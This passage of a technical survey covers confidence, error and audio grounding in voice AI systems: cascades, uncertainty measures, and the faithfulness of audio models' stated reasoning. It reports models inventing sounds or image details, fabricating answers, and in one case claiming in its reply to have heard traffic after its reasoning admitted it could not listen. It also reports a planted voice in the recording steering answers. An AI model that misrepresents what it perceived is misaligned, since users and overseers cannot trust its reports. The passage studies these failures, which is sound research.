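Suppose an agent hears 90% of questions correctly and gives the right answer to 95% of those. It also gives the right answer to 10% of the questions it mishears, either by luck or because the mistake didn't change the answer. Overall, it is right 86.5% of the time (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.865).

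In a cascade, the text model receives only a clean-looking transcript, so it still reports 95%. If the caller then walks onto a noisy street and the recogniser gets only 60% of questions right, the true figure drops to 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.61, but the model's report stays at 95%. The model may be perfectly calibrated on typed questions, so a developer who tested it only on text would not find the problem.

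Relabelling every "95%" as "86.5%" would remove the calibration error in the quiet room, but it would leave an error of more than 25 points on the street and an AUROC of 0.5 in both places. An agent that could tell when it had misheard, and reported 95% or 10% accordingly, would do much better:

| Condition | Heard correctly | Answers that are right | Text model's report | AUROC of that report | AUROC if the agent knew when it had misheard |
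|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet room | 90% | 86.5% | 95% | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Noisy street | 60% | 61% | 95% | 0.50 | 0.93 |

Knowing about mishearing helps more on the street because it accounts for 92% of the wrong answers there, against two-thirds in the quiet room.

### What noise does to a cascade

Jung and Choi (2026) measured the loss directly in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades*. They had a synthetic voice speak 1,500 Korean questions, added background noise at seven levels, and transcribed the result with the recogniser Whisper. The noise levels are in decibels, positive when the speech is stronger than the noise and negative when it is weaker. They then gave a text model the transcript and a written passage that contained the answer. They also tested Qwen2.5-Omni, an end-to-end model built on roughly the same text backbone as Qwen2.5-7B, one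 of their text models.

| Question as the system received it | Characters the recogniser got wrong | Exact answers, cascade with Qwen2.5-7B | Exact answers, Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct text | – | 72.9% | – |
| Speech without added noise | 3% | 72.3% | 76.1% |
| Speech at +5 decibels | 7% | 70.5% | 75.1% |
| Speech at −5 decibels | 26% | 59.0% | 65.2% |
| Speech at −10 decibels | 50% | 45.6% | 55.5% |

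The average error rate is a poor guide to any one question. When the recogniser turned "the Qing dynasty" into "the first dynasty", a single wrong character produced a different question that still looked sensible. In 1,206 cases with exactly one wrong character, the cascade gave an exact answer only 53.4% of the time. In *VākQA* (2026), a benchmark of spoken questions in Telugu, the recogniser replaced the word for ringworm with a similar-sounding one, and the text model answered "heat" instead of "fungus". Across the benchmark, automatic transcripts led to worse answers on 11.9% of questions and better ones on 4.8%.

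A stronger text model did not make up for the loss. Jung and Choi tested four models, and at the heaviest noise level each kept roughly two-thirds of the score it reached with correct text. They also tried adding a note to the prompt that the question came from a speech recogniser and might contain errors, but the note didn't identify which words to doubt. The two largest models' scores changed by less than one percentage point, and one of the smaller models lost about 3.5 points.

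The end-to-end model did better at every noise level, but not all of its lead comes from having access to the audio. It was also more accurate with clean speech than the text model was with perfect text. Its lead grew from 3.8 points without noise to 9.9 points at −10 decibels, and this growth is better evidence that a transcript discards useful information about the sound.

### What the transcript leaves out

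A recogniser generally has more information than its transcript shows. It scores competing words as it processes the sound, but a cascade usually passes on only the sequence with the best overall score. Dighe, Su and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Exploiting ASR Uncertainty*, call this best transcript an "information bottleneck". In one of their examples, the speaker said "five" and the best transcript was "hive". The recogniser had given "five" nearly the same score, but a text model that received only "hive" would have had no indication that the word might be a number.

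The recogniser can instead pass on the whole list, or a word confusion network, which gives the candidate words for each position in the sentence and their probabilities. In the refund call, the network might give "fifteen" a probability of 0.6 and "fifty" 0.4. The text model could then report that "fifteen" was only about 60% likely to be right, or ask the caller to confirm the amount.

However, text models don't automatically make good use of alternative transcripts. Dighe and colleagues asked Vicuna, a small chat model, to judge whether a person was talking to a voice assistant or to someone else. It misclassified 30.0% of remarks meant for other people as commands when given only the best transcript, and 43.0% when given eight candidates. The alternatives helped only after the researchers trained the model on the task. The error rate was then 8.3% with one transcript and 4.7% with eight.

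Everson, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards ASR Robust Spoken Language Understanding Through In-Context Learning*, gave GPT-3.5 questions in which a vertical bar separated the candidates for a doubtful word, as in "game|gain". With one worked example in the prompt, this raised the share of exact answers from 43.0% to 44.7%, compared with 47.9% for a perfect transcript. Without the example, the alternatives made the results slightly worse, and smaller models did not benefit. In very heavy noise, so many of the extra words were wrong that the single best transcript worked better. The format may have limited the gain, because it marked which words were in doubt but not how likely each candidate was. Newer models may do better. Both studies measured how well the systems performed their tasks, so they do not show whether a text model with this information would state its confidence more accurately.

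The recogniser's own probabilities also have to be reliable. *Proactive for Uncertainty* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes three weaknesses. First, recognisers are often miscalibrated. Second, they attach confidence only to the words they output, so a word they miss entirely has no score. If the recogniser dropped "not" from "do not send the refund", every remaining word could have high confidence. Third, the score doesn't distinguish a word obscured by noise from a clear word that is unfamiliar to the recogniser, such as a rare name. Asking the caller to repeat the word may help if noise obscured it, but probably won't if the word is unfamiliar. In that case, it would be better to ask her to spell it.

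Peng and colleagues therefore trained small detectors on the recogniser's internal activations. The detectors caught 58.0% of errors caused by unfamiliar vocabulary or accents, compared with 23.7% for a standard confidence measure at the same false-alarm rate. A language model then used the diagnosis to choose a question for the caller. This reduced the word error rate by up to 31%, but the callers were simulated. A language model wrote their replies, and a synthetic voice read them.

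In *Ask, Don't Guess*, Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026) describe a system designed to interrupt the speaker as little as possible. It looks for stretches of the transcript that a clearer recording would improve and asks the speaker to repeat only those. It ignores errors that repetition wouldn't fix, such as confusion between words that sound the same. They tested it on meetings and dinner parties recorded with distant microphones, and compared detectors with each set so that 70% of the tokens it flagged were wrong. Flagging tokens by the entropy of the recogniser's output caught between 4.0% and 18.5% of the wrong tokens. Their trained detector caught between 32.5% and 49.4% in three of the four collections of recordings, but only 10.0% in the fourth, where entropy caught 11.0%. Targeted repetition reduced the word error rate by up to 24%.

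Such a system asks "fifty or fifteen?" mostly when it has probably misheard. Some deployed products apparently do something similar. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), written by the developers of Polaris, a voice system for patients, describes a step that asks for clarification when the recogniser's confidence is low or a drug name or dose is implausible. In all these designs, the doubt about what was heard comes from the recogniser or a detector attached to it, not from the language model.

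### Uncertainty in models that take audio directly

An end-to-end model can answer without first transcribing its input, so doubt about the sound could affect its answer directly. Two studies tested how well various measures of uncertainty separate such models' right answers from their wrong ones. Both gave the models a written question and a recording of speech, music or other sounds.

Kuan, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Walking Through Uncertainty*, tested Audio Flamingo 3 and two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni on six benchmarks and found that semantic entropy and P(True) generally did better than measures based on the probability of the whole response. Grace and Wang (2026), in *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs*, tested four models on five of the same benchmarks. In their multiple-choice results, the probability of the first token had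 the highest average AUROC, at 0.740, compared with 0.708 for semantic entropy over ten samples. Self-verification, their version of P(True), did poorly.

The studies share two models, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and Audio Flamingo 3, and four benchmarks of general understanding and reasoning. Averaging the published AUROC values over just those gives a fairer comparison:

| Measure | Kuan and colleagues | Grace and Wang |
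|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first token | Not tested | 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy over the answer options, ten samples | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Self-verification | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Entropy of the whole response | 0.63 to 0.64 | Not tested |

Most of the conflict between the two studies is only apparent. They agree closely on semantic entropy, and they differ on token probabilities because they used different measures of them. Grace and Wang told the model to begin its response with the letter of the option it chose, so the probability of the first token was the probability of the answer. The other study's measures add up or average over every token in the response, so they also reflect the wording.

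When the answer is a single letter, ten samples mainly give a coarser estimate of the first-token probability. A model that gives an option a probability of 97% will choose it all ten times in about three-quarters of cases, which makes it look the same as a model that gives it 99.9%. The first-token probability distinguishes the two and needs no extra computation.

The difference on self-verification is harder to explain. Grace and Wang based one of their prompts on the earlier study, yet their scores are much lower. The two studies may have scored the model's verdict differently, since Kuan and colleagues compared the probabilities of "true" and "false", while Grace and Wang describe using the probability of a positive reply. This uncertainty matters because self-verification is the closest of these measures to a self-report, although neither team asked the models to state their confidence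 in words or numbers.

Results were less predictable on unanswerable questions, which AQUA-Bench includes. On that benchmark, Kuan and colleagues found that self-verification worked best for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, with an AUROC of 0.79, but was close to chance for the smaller version, at 0.52. Audio Flamingo 3 was right only 18% of the time. Grace and Wang found a partial explanation when they moved the right answer through every position in the list. Audio Flamingo 3 chose it 19.7% of the time when it was option E, where the benchmark normally puts the option to abstain, and 54.5% of the time in the other positions. Much of the apparent inability to recognise missing evidence may therefore be a bias against option E.

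Kuan and colleagues divided the questions in the speech benchmark MMSU into those that mainly test perception and those that mainly test reasoning. For all three models, semantic entropy was worse at identifying errors on the perception questions, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.72, compared with 0.75 to 0.82 on the reasoning questions. This suggests that the models' uncertainty reflects errors in reasoning better than errors in perceiving sound. But the models were also far less accurate on the perception questions, which can itself affect the AUROC. On a second benchmark, MMAR, the gap was smaller, and for P(True) it was reversed.

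### Taking the recording or the options away

Grace and Wang also removed the recording but kept the question and options. Accuracy fell by 17.8 percentage points, and the AUROC of the uncertainty measures fell by about 0.10 on average. Removing the question instead reduced the AUROC by only 0.01, perhaps because options such as "a dog barking" make the question easy to guess. The models' uncertainty therefore depends on the sound. However, average uncertainty rose by only about a quarter without the recording, a small increase given that the models had lost their main evidence.

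They tried to use this dependence to improve the estimates by running each question a second time with silence in place of the recording. They then discounted uncertainty according to how much of it the recording had removed. On average, this measure did about as well as the first-token probability, but no better.

Multiple-choice questions are also unlike a telephone call, in which the agent has to compose its own answers. When Grace and Wang removed the options from four of the benchmarks, average accuracy fell from 57.6% to 36.6%. Semantic entropy and the entropy of the most uncertain token in the reply were still useful as warnings, with average AUROCs of 0.697 and 0.694. The first token was less informative than it had been with multiple-choice questions, since it might be only the opening word of a sentence.

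### Questions that the recording does not answer

Nesterenko and colleagues, who built the probe for unanswerable questions, also studied what a model does when a recording doesn't contain the answer. They compared Qwen2-Audio, an end-to-end model, with a cascade in which Whisper transcribed the recording and Qwen2.5-7B answered from the transcript. If the cascade could tell that the answer was missing, the recording must have contained enough information to tell, so Qwen2-Audio's failure to do so would be a failure of reasoning rather than hearing.

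The first test used 100 questions about passages read by a synthetic voice, 40 of them unanswerable. Qwen2-Audio invented answers to 92.5% of the unanswerable questions, in one case naming Johann Gutenberg as the printer of Luther's writings of 1521. When the prompt told it to say if the recording lacked the information, that rate fell to 17.5%, but it also refused 61.7% of the answerable questions. The cascade appeared much better at recognising missing evidence. With the same instruction, it invented answers to 2.5% of the unanswerable questions and refused 6.7% of the answerable ones.

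They then used human recordings and questions from SQuAD 2.0, an existing collection in which people wrote unanswerable questions to look answerable. The test had 376 questions, 235 of them unanswerable, and 40 speakers. The cascade's apparent advantage disappeared. With the instruction to abstain, it invented answers to 67.7% of the unanswerable questions, and Qwen2-Audio to 69.8%. The cascade also refused more of the answerable questions, 11.3% against Qwen2-Audio's 0.7%.

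Both the voices and the questions had changed, so the researchers needed to separate their effects. For 26 of the passages they had a synthetic and a human recording, and they asked the same 214 questions about each version. Of these, 126 were unanswerable. The table shows how often each system invented an answer when told to abstain if the information was missing:

| Source of the questions | Voice | Cascade | Qwen2-Audio |
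|---|---|---|---|
| Generated for the study | Synthetic | 2.5% | 17.5% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Synthetic | 11.1% | 78.6% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Human | 65.9% | 72.2% |

Changing the voice raised the cascade's rate by 54.8 percentage points but made no statistically reliable difference to Qwen2-Audio. Almost all the damage to Qwen2-Audio came with the harder questions, but the passages and the length of the recordings changed along with the difficulty. Only the comparison between the two voices kept everything else the same.

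Nesterenko and colleagues attribute the cascade's collapse to transcription, the one stage that the end-to-end model lacks. The design supports this, but it is not obvious how a worse transcript leads to more invented answers. The cascade's accuracy on answerable questions fell much less, from 86.4% to 71.6%, so transcription errors would have to interfere with abstaining far more than with answering. Garbled names in a passage may make the text model worse at noticing that the passage doesn't mention something.

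### How far synthetic speech can stand in for a caller

Synthetic speech is cheap, so researchers often use it to test voice systems. *S³-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for scientific voice assistants, reports that four people checked 400 of its synthetic clips and judged 98% to 100% of them phonetically accurate. This is a sensible check for mispronounced terms, but it cannot show that a test is realistic. Unusually clear speech is easy to transcribe, which misled Nesterenko and colleagues at first.

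Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Twins*, measured how well synthetic Turkish speech substitutes for real recordings in testing speech recognisers. They made synthetic copies of 507 recordings and ran the copies and the originals through several recognisers. They rated each synthetic test set by how many randomly chosen real recordings would estimate the true error rate equally well. The 507 copies in a standard voice from the speech engine XTTS were equivalent to only about nine real recordings. The recognisers' word error rate on those copies was 5.7 percentage points too low.

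The problem varies by engine. A standard voice from a second engine, Chatterbox, produced an error rate close to the real one and was worth 56 recordings. Speech from a third, VoxCPM2, was so easy to recognise that its 507 copies were worth about two. Nesterenko and colleagues used a single synthetic voice, so a different one might have given a much smaller gap than the one between 11.1% and 65.9%.

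In Tuncer and colleagues' tests, adding noise to synthetic copies of recordings brought the average error rate close to that of the real recordings, but made the copies worse at predicting which sentences would be hard for recognisers. Cloning the original speaker's voice improved that prediction. The best synthetic set combined cloned Chatterbox voices with the background sound of the real recordings, and was as useful as 70 to 122 real recordings, depending on the recognisers.

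This matters especially for studying confidence, because a good confidence report has to be low on the sentences the agent misheard. A test with the right average error rate could still favour the wrong system if its hard sentences differ from those that are hard in real calls. Jung and Choi's experiment added noise to one synthetic voice, so it is more reliable on how accuracy declines than on which questions a cascade would mishear in real calls.

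### A sign in the activations that the answers did not show

Both systems still invented most of their answers on human recordings when told to abstain, so Nesterenko and colleagues used their probe to look inside Qwen2-Audio for a signal that it was about to invent an answer. They tested the probe on passages left out of its training so that it could not succeed just by recognising a passage. The best version reached an AUROC of 0.773 at predicting which of the 235 unanswerable questions the model would answer.

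As an alternative, they computed semantic entropy from ten sampled replies to each question. Its AUROC was 0.506, no better than chance, so it did not separate questions that the model's activations had separated. For 92% of the questions, all ten samples received the same verdict, usually because the model had invented an answer every time.

Kuan and colleagues, and Grace and Wang, found semantic entropy useful on AQUA-Bench, but their test was easier than the probe's in one respect. It mixed answerable and unanswerable questions, so a measure could score well by separating the two groups. The probe's questions were all unanswerable, so it had to find differences among them. AQUA-Bench also contains no speech, according to Nesterenko and colleagues.

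The probe's sample is small. The model would not go on to answer only 25 of the 235 questions (the negative cases), and the 95% interval for the AUROC is 0.67 to 0.86. The AUROC of 0.773 is the best of sixteen results, but several neighbouring combinations of layer and position scored between 0.73 and 0.77, so the finding does not depend on one lucky choice.

The probe seems to detect whether the model has found an answer in what it heard, more than whether it heard the words correctly. It worked on activations from the end of the prompt, where the model had processed both the recording and the question. Activations averaged over the recording alone gave no usable signal at any layer. An agent would therefore need a separate signal to recognize that it might have misheard "fifty" as "fifteen".

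Giving a model such a signal may not be enough to make it act sensibly. Grace and Wang showed their models an uncertainty score for an earlier answer and let them revise it. Accuracy fell by 10.4 to 12.3 percentage points, and by up to 23.6 points when the models reasoned before revising. Kuan and colleagues had more success with a fixed rule outside the model, which sent uncertain questions to a slower procedure that described the recording and then reasoned step by step. This raised Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy from 71% to 76% on one benchmark. The rule did not help on another, where the slower procedure was less accurate than answering directly. Nesterenko and colleagues propose a similar rule that uses the probe to decide whether the model should answer at all, but they have not yet measured how many good answers it would block.

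## Audio grounding: whether stated reasoning about a recording rests on the recording

An audio model that answers a question about a recording can also describe what it heard. This description has audio grounding if it depends on what is in the recording. A description can be true without being grounded. For example, a model that reads a question about a man holding a dog lead may write "I hear barking" and be right, but the description isn't grounded if the model would have written the same thing when given that question with a recording of rain.

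Grounding is a link between the recording and the written reasoning, whereas faithfulness is a link between the written reasoning and the answer. Either can hold without the other. Suppose the recording contains a barking dog and the question is which animal the man has on his lead:

| | The written reasoning determined the answer | Something else determined the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The description came from the recording | The model hears barking, writes that down and answers "dog" because of it | The model hears barking and writes that down, but answers "dog" because of the lead |
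| The description did not come from the recording | The model invents a purr and answers "cat" because of it | The model answers "dog" because of the lead and invents a growl to support it |

A model that reports a purr that isn't in the recording and reasons carefully from it would pass a test of faithfulness. *SonicBench* (2026) describes a real case of this sort. A model correctly compared the reverberation in two recordings when it answered directly, but when it reasoned first, it described reverberation that contradicted the signal and chose the wrong recording.

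Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Interspeech 2026 Audio Reasoning Challenge*, give an example in which both links seem to have failed. A model had to judge the depth of a well from the sound of a stone thrown into it. The sound took eight seconds to return, but the model put the delay at 2 to 2.5 seconds. Its formula, half the delay times the speed of sound, would give a depth of 340 to 425 metres, but the model chose the correct answer, 200 to 300 metres.

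### Noise, silence and a planted voice

Mousavi, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models*, tested both links in Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni. They used MMAU and MMAR, two sets of 1,000 questions about speech, music and other sounds, and SAKURA, which covers animal sounds and speakers' language, gender and emotion. Each model reasoned step by step about the original recording and then about an altered one. The researchers altered the recordings in three ways:

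- They added white noise, at levels from 20 decibels below the recording to 20 decibels above it.
- They silenced between 20% and 100% of the recording, in pieces spread over its whole length.
- They added a synthetic voice, no louder than the original sound, that repeated either the right answer or a wrong one.

A text model, Mistral Small, then compared the two pieces of reasoning and rated their consistency from 1 (contradictory) to 5 (identical in meaning).

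Both models held up until the noise was as strong as the recording, or until silence covered more than 60% of it. The table shows the consistency scores with a fifth of the recording silenced and with all of it silenced:

| Questions | Audio Flamingo 3, 20% silenced | Audio Flamingo 3, all silenced | Qwen2.5-Omni, 20% silenced | Qwen2.5-Omni, all silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal sounds | 4.60 | 3.01 | 4.68 | 2.35 |
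| Language | 4.32 | 2.63 | 4.62 | 2.40 |
| Gender | 4.35 | 2.87 | 3.89 | 2.95 |
| Emotion | 4.04 | 3.10 | 3.45 | 2.64 |
| MMAR | 3.97 | 3.19 | 4.01 | 2.81 |
| MMAU | 4.41 | 3.65 | 4.45 | 3.39 |

Mousavi and colleagues conclude from the 3.65 on MMAU that Audio Flamingo 3 often invents reasoning when there is nothing to hear. Qwen2.5-Omni often wrote that it could hear no signal, an accurate self-report that lowered its consistency score.

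The planted voice reduced accuracy the most. When it named a wrong animal, Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy on animal sounds fell from about 75% to about 25%. Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy fell somewhat less. Mousavi and colleagues suggest that the models rely more on words than on other sounds. However, the voice was part of the recording, so a model that followed it was still using the recording, only the wrong part of it. The test resembles the hints that researchers plant in written prompts, with a voice in place of the professor. The study measured only accuracy and consistency, so it doesn't show whether the models' reasoning mentioned the voice. A television in a caller's room could mislead a voice agent in the same way.

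### What a consistency score can miss

Mistral Small compared two texts without hearing either recording, so its score is only an indirect sign of invented sounds. If the tested model based its original reasoning on the question and the answer options, it could reason the same way about silence without inventing any sound.

Models can answer many benchmark questions without hearing the recording. Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, cite an MMAU question that asks for the source of "the moo sound". They gave eight models the questions with no audio, and the models kept 60% to 72% of their usual accuracy. Audio Flamingo 3 scored 60.9% on MMAU without audio and 75.0% with it, where guessing would give 25%. On MMAR it scored 33.1% without audio and 58.8% with it. Its consistency score in silence was also higher on MMAU than on MMAR, as we would expect if the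 score partly reflects how much the question gives away. *Measuring Audio's Impact on Correctness* (2025) found much the same using silent recordings, which are not quite equivalent to no audio. Models averaged 49.8% on MMAU with those recordings.

A low score doesn't prove grounding either, because a model that invented barking the first time and thunder the second would also score low. The two models also differ less than the headline examples suggest, since Qwen2.5-Omni scored only 0.26 lower on MMAU and slightly higher on gender. The score of 3.65 is good evidence that silence changed the reasoning less than it should have, but it doesn't show how often the model invented sounds.

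A more direct test is to remove one sound and ask about it. *Right Answers, Inconsistent Evidence* (2026) mixes separate recordings, so the researchers know which sounds each version contains. In one example, the mixture contained a creaking door and footsteps, and Qwen3-Omni correctly answered that a creaking door was present. With the door removed, the model still favoured "present" over "absent" for the door by about 18 to 1. With only the door left, the ratio was about 2.4 to 1. The model's correct answer about the mixture therefore seems to have depended more on the footsteps than on the door.

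Mao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Scaling Fails*, checked the sounds that models mentioned in their reasoning about MMAR. Gemini 3 Pro described each recording, then compared the model's reasoning with that description. Of the sounds that Audio Flamingo 3 mentioned, 26.0% were absent or misidentified. Qwen2.5-Omni acknowledged silence more often, but it was no more accurate about ordinary recordings, with 29.6% absent or misidentified. The figure for GPT-4o-Audio was 17.2%. These results depend on how well Gemini identifies sounds, because it would count a real sound that it missed as absent. Replacing Gemini with GPT-5 changed the results by at most 2.1%.

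In the open models that Mao and colleagues examined most closely, a smaller share of the sounds mentioned in longer reasoning were correct and relevant. They conclude that models rely less on the recording as they write. Difficult recordings could instead cause both longer reasoning and more mistakes.

### Altering the reasoning instead of the recording

Mousavi and colleagues tested whether the reasoning affected the answer by altering the reasoning in the four ways Lanham and colleagues had devised for text models. Rewording it left almost all the answers the same. Cutting it short, inserting mistakes or replacing it with meaningless text changed more answers as the alterations became more extensive. The written reasoning therefore did affect the answers of these two models, even though it was not always grounded in the recording.

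Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran a similar test, giving nine models the recording, the question and a corrupted piece of reasoning that was either irrelevant ("I love dog") or wrong about the sound. They think a good model should reject false reasoning and return to the recording, whereas Mousavi and colleagues count an answer that survives an inserted mistake as a sign of unfaithfulness.

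As with text models, an unchanged answer may mean that the model rejected the altered reasoning or that its written reasoning doesn't affect its answers. Li and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-audio, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-Omni rejected the false reasoning and went back to the recording, while the written reasoning of R1-AQA and Qwen2-Audio had no effect on their answers. Qwen2.5-Omni resisted altered reasoning in this study but followed it in the other. One possible reason is that Li and colleagues' corruptions were often absurd, which made them easier to reject than plausible mistakes.

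### Reasoning from a transcript

The *Step-Audio-R1 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company StepFun, argues that audio models ground their reasoning poorly because they learned to reason from examples written by text models, and so reason as if they were working from a transcript or caption. Such a model might call a song melancholy because the lyrics mention sadness, and ignore the minor key and the falling melody. StepFun calls this "textual surrogate reasoning".

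The report supports the claim with case studies and gives no estimate of how common the fault is. In one case, an earlier version of the model was asked what a speaker's voice revealed about their occupation. It wrote that it could not hear any audio and that the user had perhaps supplied a transcript, then inferred a job in statistics from the words "prior" and "noise parameter". The speaker had said those words, so the model had received the speech but treated it as text. This is consistent with the effect of the planted voice and with the earlier finding that Ultravox behaves as though it transcribes speech internally.

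StepFun tried to correct the fault by repeating a cycle of training:

1. The model answers questions that require attention to the sound itself, such as its pitch, rhythm or timbre, and writes several chains of thought for each.
2. A filter keeps the chains that mention features of the sound, are coherent and, where the answer is known, reach it.
3. The model trains on those chains, together with written reasoning problems.
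4. Reinforcement learning then gives a reward of 0.8 for a right answer about a recording and 0.2 for including any reasoning.

As the report describes them, neither the filter nor the reward checks whether the features a chain mentions are in the recording. This training could therefore teach a model to talk about sound without improving how accurately it perceives sound.

The benchmark results don't settle whether the new model's stated reasoning rests on the recording. It scored 98.7% on Big Bench Audio, up from 59.1% for its predecessor, Step-Audio 2, but an accurate transcript would probably be enough to solve that benchmark's spoken logic problems. On MMAU, which includes music and environmental sounds, the score went from 78.0% to 77.7%, but on MMSU, a test of speech understanding, it rose from 64.3% to 75.9%.

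In an independent check, Mao and colleagues found that Step-Audio-R1 failed to mention only 6.8% of the sounds it needed for its answers, compared with 52.9% for Audio Flamingo 3. But 24.8% of the sounds it did mention were absent from the recording or misidentified, almost as high a share as for Audio Flamingo 3. They did not test the model as it was before this training, so we can't tell from their comparison how much the training changed.

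StepFun also trained the model's self-reports directly. Of the base model's 5,000 test responses, 6.76% contained the false claim that it could not process audio. Filtering out such claims during training reduced the rate to 2.63%, and training on 8,000 pairs of good and bad responses reduced it to 0.02%. This training could have removed the false claims without making the model use the sound any more than before.

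In one example that the report presents as a success, a model was asked to judge from the background noise where a speaker was. The model wrote in its reasoning, "since I can't listen to it, I have to rely on the context given". It considered where people usually talk about government and settled on a street with traffic. Its final reply described the background sound as "subtle but consistent", so a user who saw only the reply would have believed that the model had heard traffic.

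### Grading the reasoning

Accuracy alone cannot detect these faults, so researchers have begun to grade the reasoning as well. The Interspeech 2026 Audio Reasoning Challenge did this for all 1,000 MMAR questions. From reasoning that people had written, Gemini 2.5 Pro derived five yes-or-no criteria for each question. For the well, one criterion was whether the model identified the eight-second interval. GPT-4o then judged which criteria the reasoning met:

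score for a question = criteria met ÷ 5 if the answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong

The reasoning about the well met two of the five criteria and scored 0.4.

The best single model in the challenge scored 65.29 out of 100. The best agent, which could call more than 40 audio tools and consult them again when its confidence was low, scored 69.83. Ma and colleagues conclude that agents reason more transparently, but more than half of the difference in scores came from accuracy. Wrong answers score zero, and the agent answered 76.9% of questions correctly, against 74.0% for the single model. Dividing each score by accuracy shows that when their answers were right, the agent met about 91% of the criteria and the single model about 88%.

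The criteria also check only whether certain points are present, so a chain that met all five could describe any number of imaginary sounds without losing marks. GPT-4o's scores agreed with human preferences on 17 of 50 pairs of chains, disagreed on two and tied on the other 31, even though people could tell those chains apart.

Li and colleagues' ARIA-Rubrics needs no human-written reasoning. It asks the model to write its response in four steps (perception, analysis, reasoning and answer) and averages six measures:

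| Measure | What it calculates |
|---|---|
| Acoustic grounding | How well the sounds the model lists match the recording, according to a network trained to pair sounds with text |
| Coherence between steps | How similar each step is in meaning to the one before |
| Coverage | Whether each step has real content, as judged by a small language model |
| Step causality | How much each step helps a small language model to predict the right answer |
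| Progress | Whether each step logically supports the next |
| Audio vocabulary | How close the words are to a list of 417 terms for sounds and their sources |

On MMAR, GPT-4o-audio had the highest average across the six measures, at 0.580 out of 1, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.569 and Qwen2.5-Omni at 0.545. R1-AQA had the lowest, at 0.435. The average correlated with human ratings of the reasoning at 0.671, higher than any single measure. The paper reports 45 raters and 450 responses for that comparison in one place and 9 raters and 90 responses in another. The smaller figures fit the design it describes.

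Only the first measure compares the reasoning with the recording. The vocabulary score rises when a model uses words about sound, whether or not the recording contains that sound. The first measure can be unstable, though. Qwen2.5-Omni had the best grounding score of the nine models on MMAR (0.434) and the worst on MMAU (0.193).

Li and colleagues stress that a model can reason well but answer incorrectly, and vice versa. In their example, models had to identify which region the sixth pronunciation of "bottle of water" in a recording came from. AudSemThinker correctly answered "India" but scored poorly on reasoning because it only asserted the accent. Qwen2.5-Omni wrongly answered "United States" but scored well, which they attribute to sound reasoning and a gap in its knowledge. But Qwen2.5-Omni also wrote that the pronunciation was the same throughout the recording, so it probably misheard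 the audio and scored well for a description that wasn't grounded in it.

Some of the divergence may also come from marking errors. Li and colleagues extracted the answers by matching text, and three of the nine models scored below 25% on MMAR, which is worse than guessing. Qwen2-Audio scored 17.7% in their study and 46.3% in Foo and colleagues' study, which used a language model to read answers that simple matching missed.

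Neither rubric tests whether the reasoning mentions what influenced the answer. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tests this in models that judge speech quality. In one experiment, copies of a clip differed only in volume. All five models that compared clips in pairs slightly favoured the version that was 6 decibels louder, with an average preference of 0.578, where 0.5 is neutral. Across this and other changes, the models' explanations rarely mentioned the feature that had changed the verdict.

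### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

Models that accept images have a similar fault. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (*Mirage*, 2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other leading models about images without supplying any. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing images more than 60% of the time. With the extra instructions that benchmarks commonly use, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. When asked to diagnose missing medical images, Gemini 3 Pro tended to report disease, including heart attacks and skin cancer.

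Four of the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual benchmark accuracy without the images, somewhat more than the audio models kept without sound. The two figures come from different models and questions, so they do not show that image models are worse. It is more useful to compare the reasoning that models wrote with an image and without one. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference, so a reader could not have told from the text which descriptions were invented.

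The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On new questions of the same kind, it was more accurate than the leading image models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, and its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. GPT-5.1 was more accurate when it invented descriptions of missing images than when the researchers told it that the images were missing and asked it to guess. Training that rewards only right answers could therefore encourage a model to invent what it saw or heard.

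## What a spoken answer leaves out: silent reasoning and progress remarks

A caller cannot read an agent's written reasoning while she waits for a reply. She hears only what the agent says aloud, and the agent has time to say very little of what it has worked out during a conversation.

Chiang and colleagues, who built the STITCH system, report that their model generates about 80 tokens a second. When it reasons in full before replying, it writes an average of 360 tokens of reasoning for each problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The caller would wait about 4.5 seconds in silence. Reading the reasoning aloud would take at least 55 seconds, because two seconds of the model's speech cover at most 13 text tokens on average.

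A voice system can avoid the silence by reasoning less, reasoning while the caller listens to an earlier part of the reply, or talking about its progress until the answer is ready. The choice affects how much the caller learns about where the answer came from.

### Reasoning while earlier words play

The model needs only about half a second to generate two seconds of speech. STITCH uses the rest of the time for reasoning. The version called STITCH-R reasons first:

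1. The model writes 100 tokens of reasoning, which it does not speak.
2. It writes the next 13 text tokens of its reply and 26 speech tokens.
3. A decoder turns the speech tokens into about two seconds of sound.
4. While the sound plays, the model repeats the first two steps.

Each round takes 139 tokens, or about 1.7 seconds, so the next piece of speech is ready before the last one ends. The other version, STITCH-S, begins with a piece of the reply and reasons afterwards, so it starts talking as quickly as a model that does not reason at all. The table gives the wait before the first sound at 80 tokens a second, ignoring the time needed to process the question and synthesise the sound:

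| Design | Tokens before the first sound | Wait | Accuracy on GSM8K | Average accuracy on five sets of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 39 | 0.5 seconds | 35.7% | 63.0% |
| All the reasoning first | 399 | 5.0 seconds | 64.9% | 79.1% |
| STITCH-R | 139 | 1.7 seconds | 58.7% | 78.7% |
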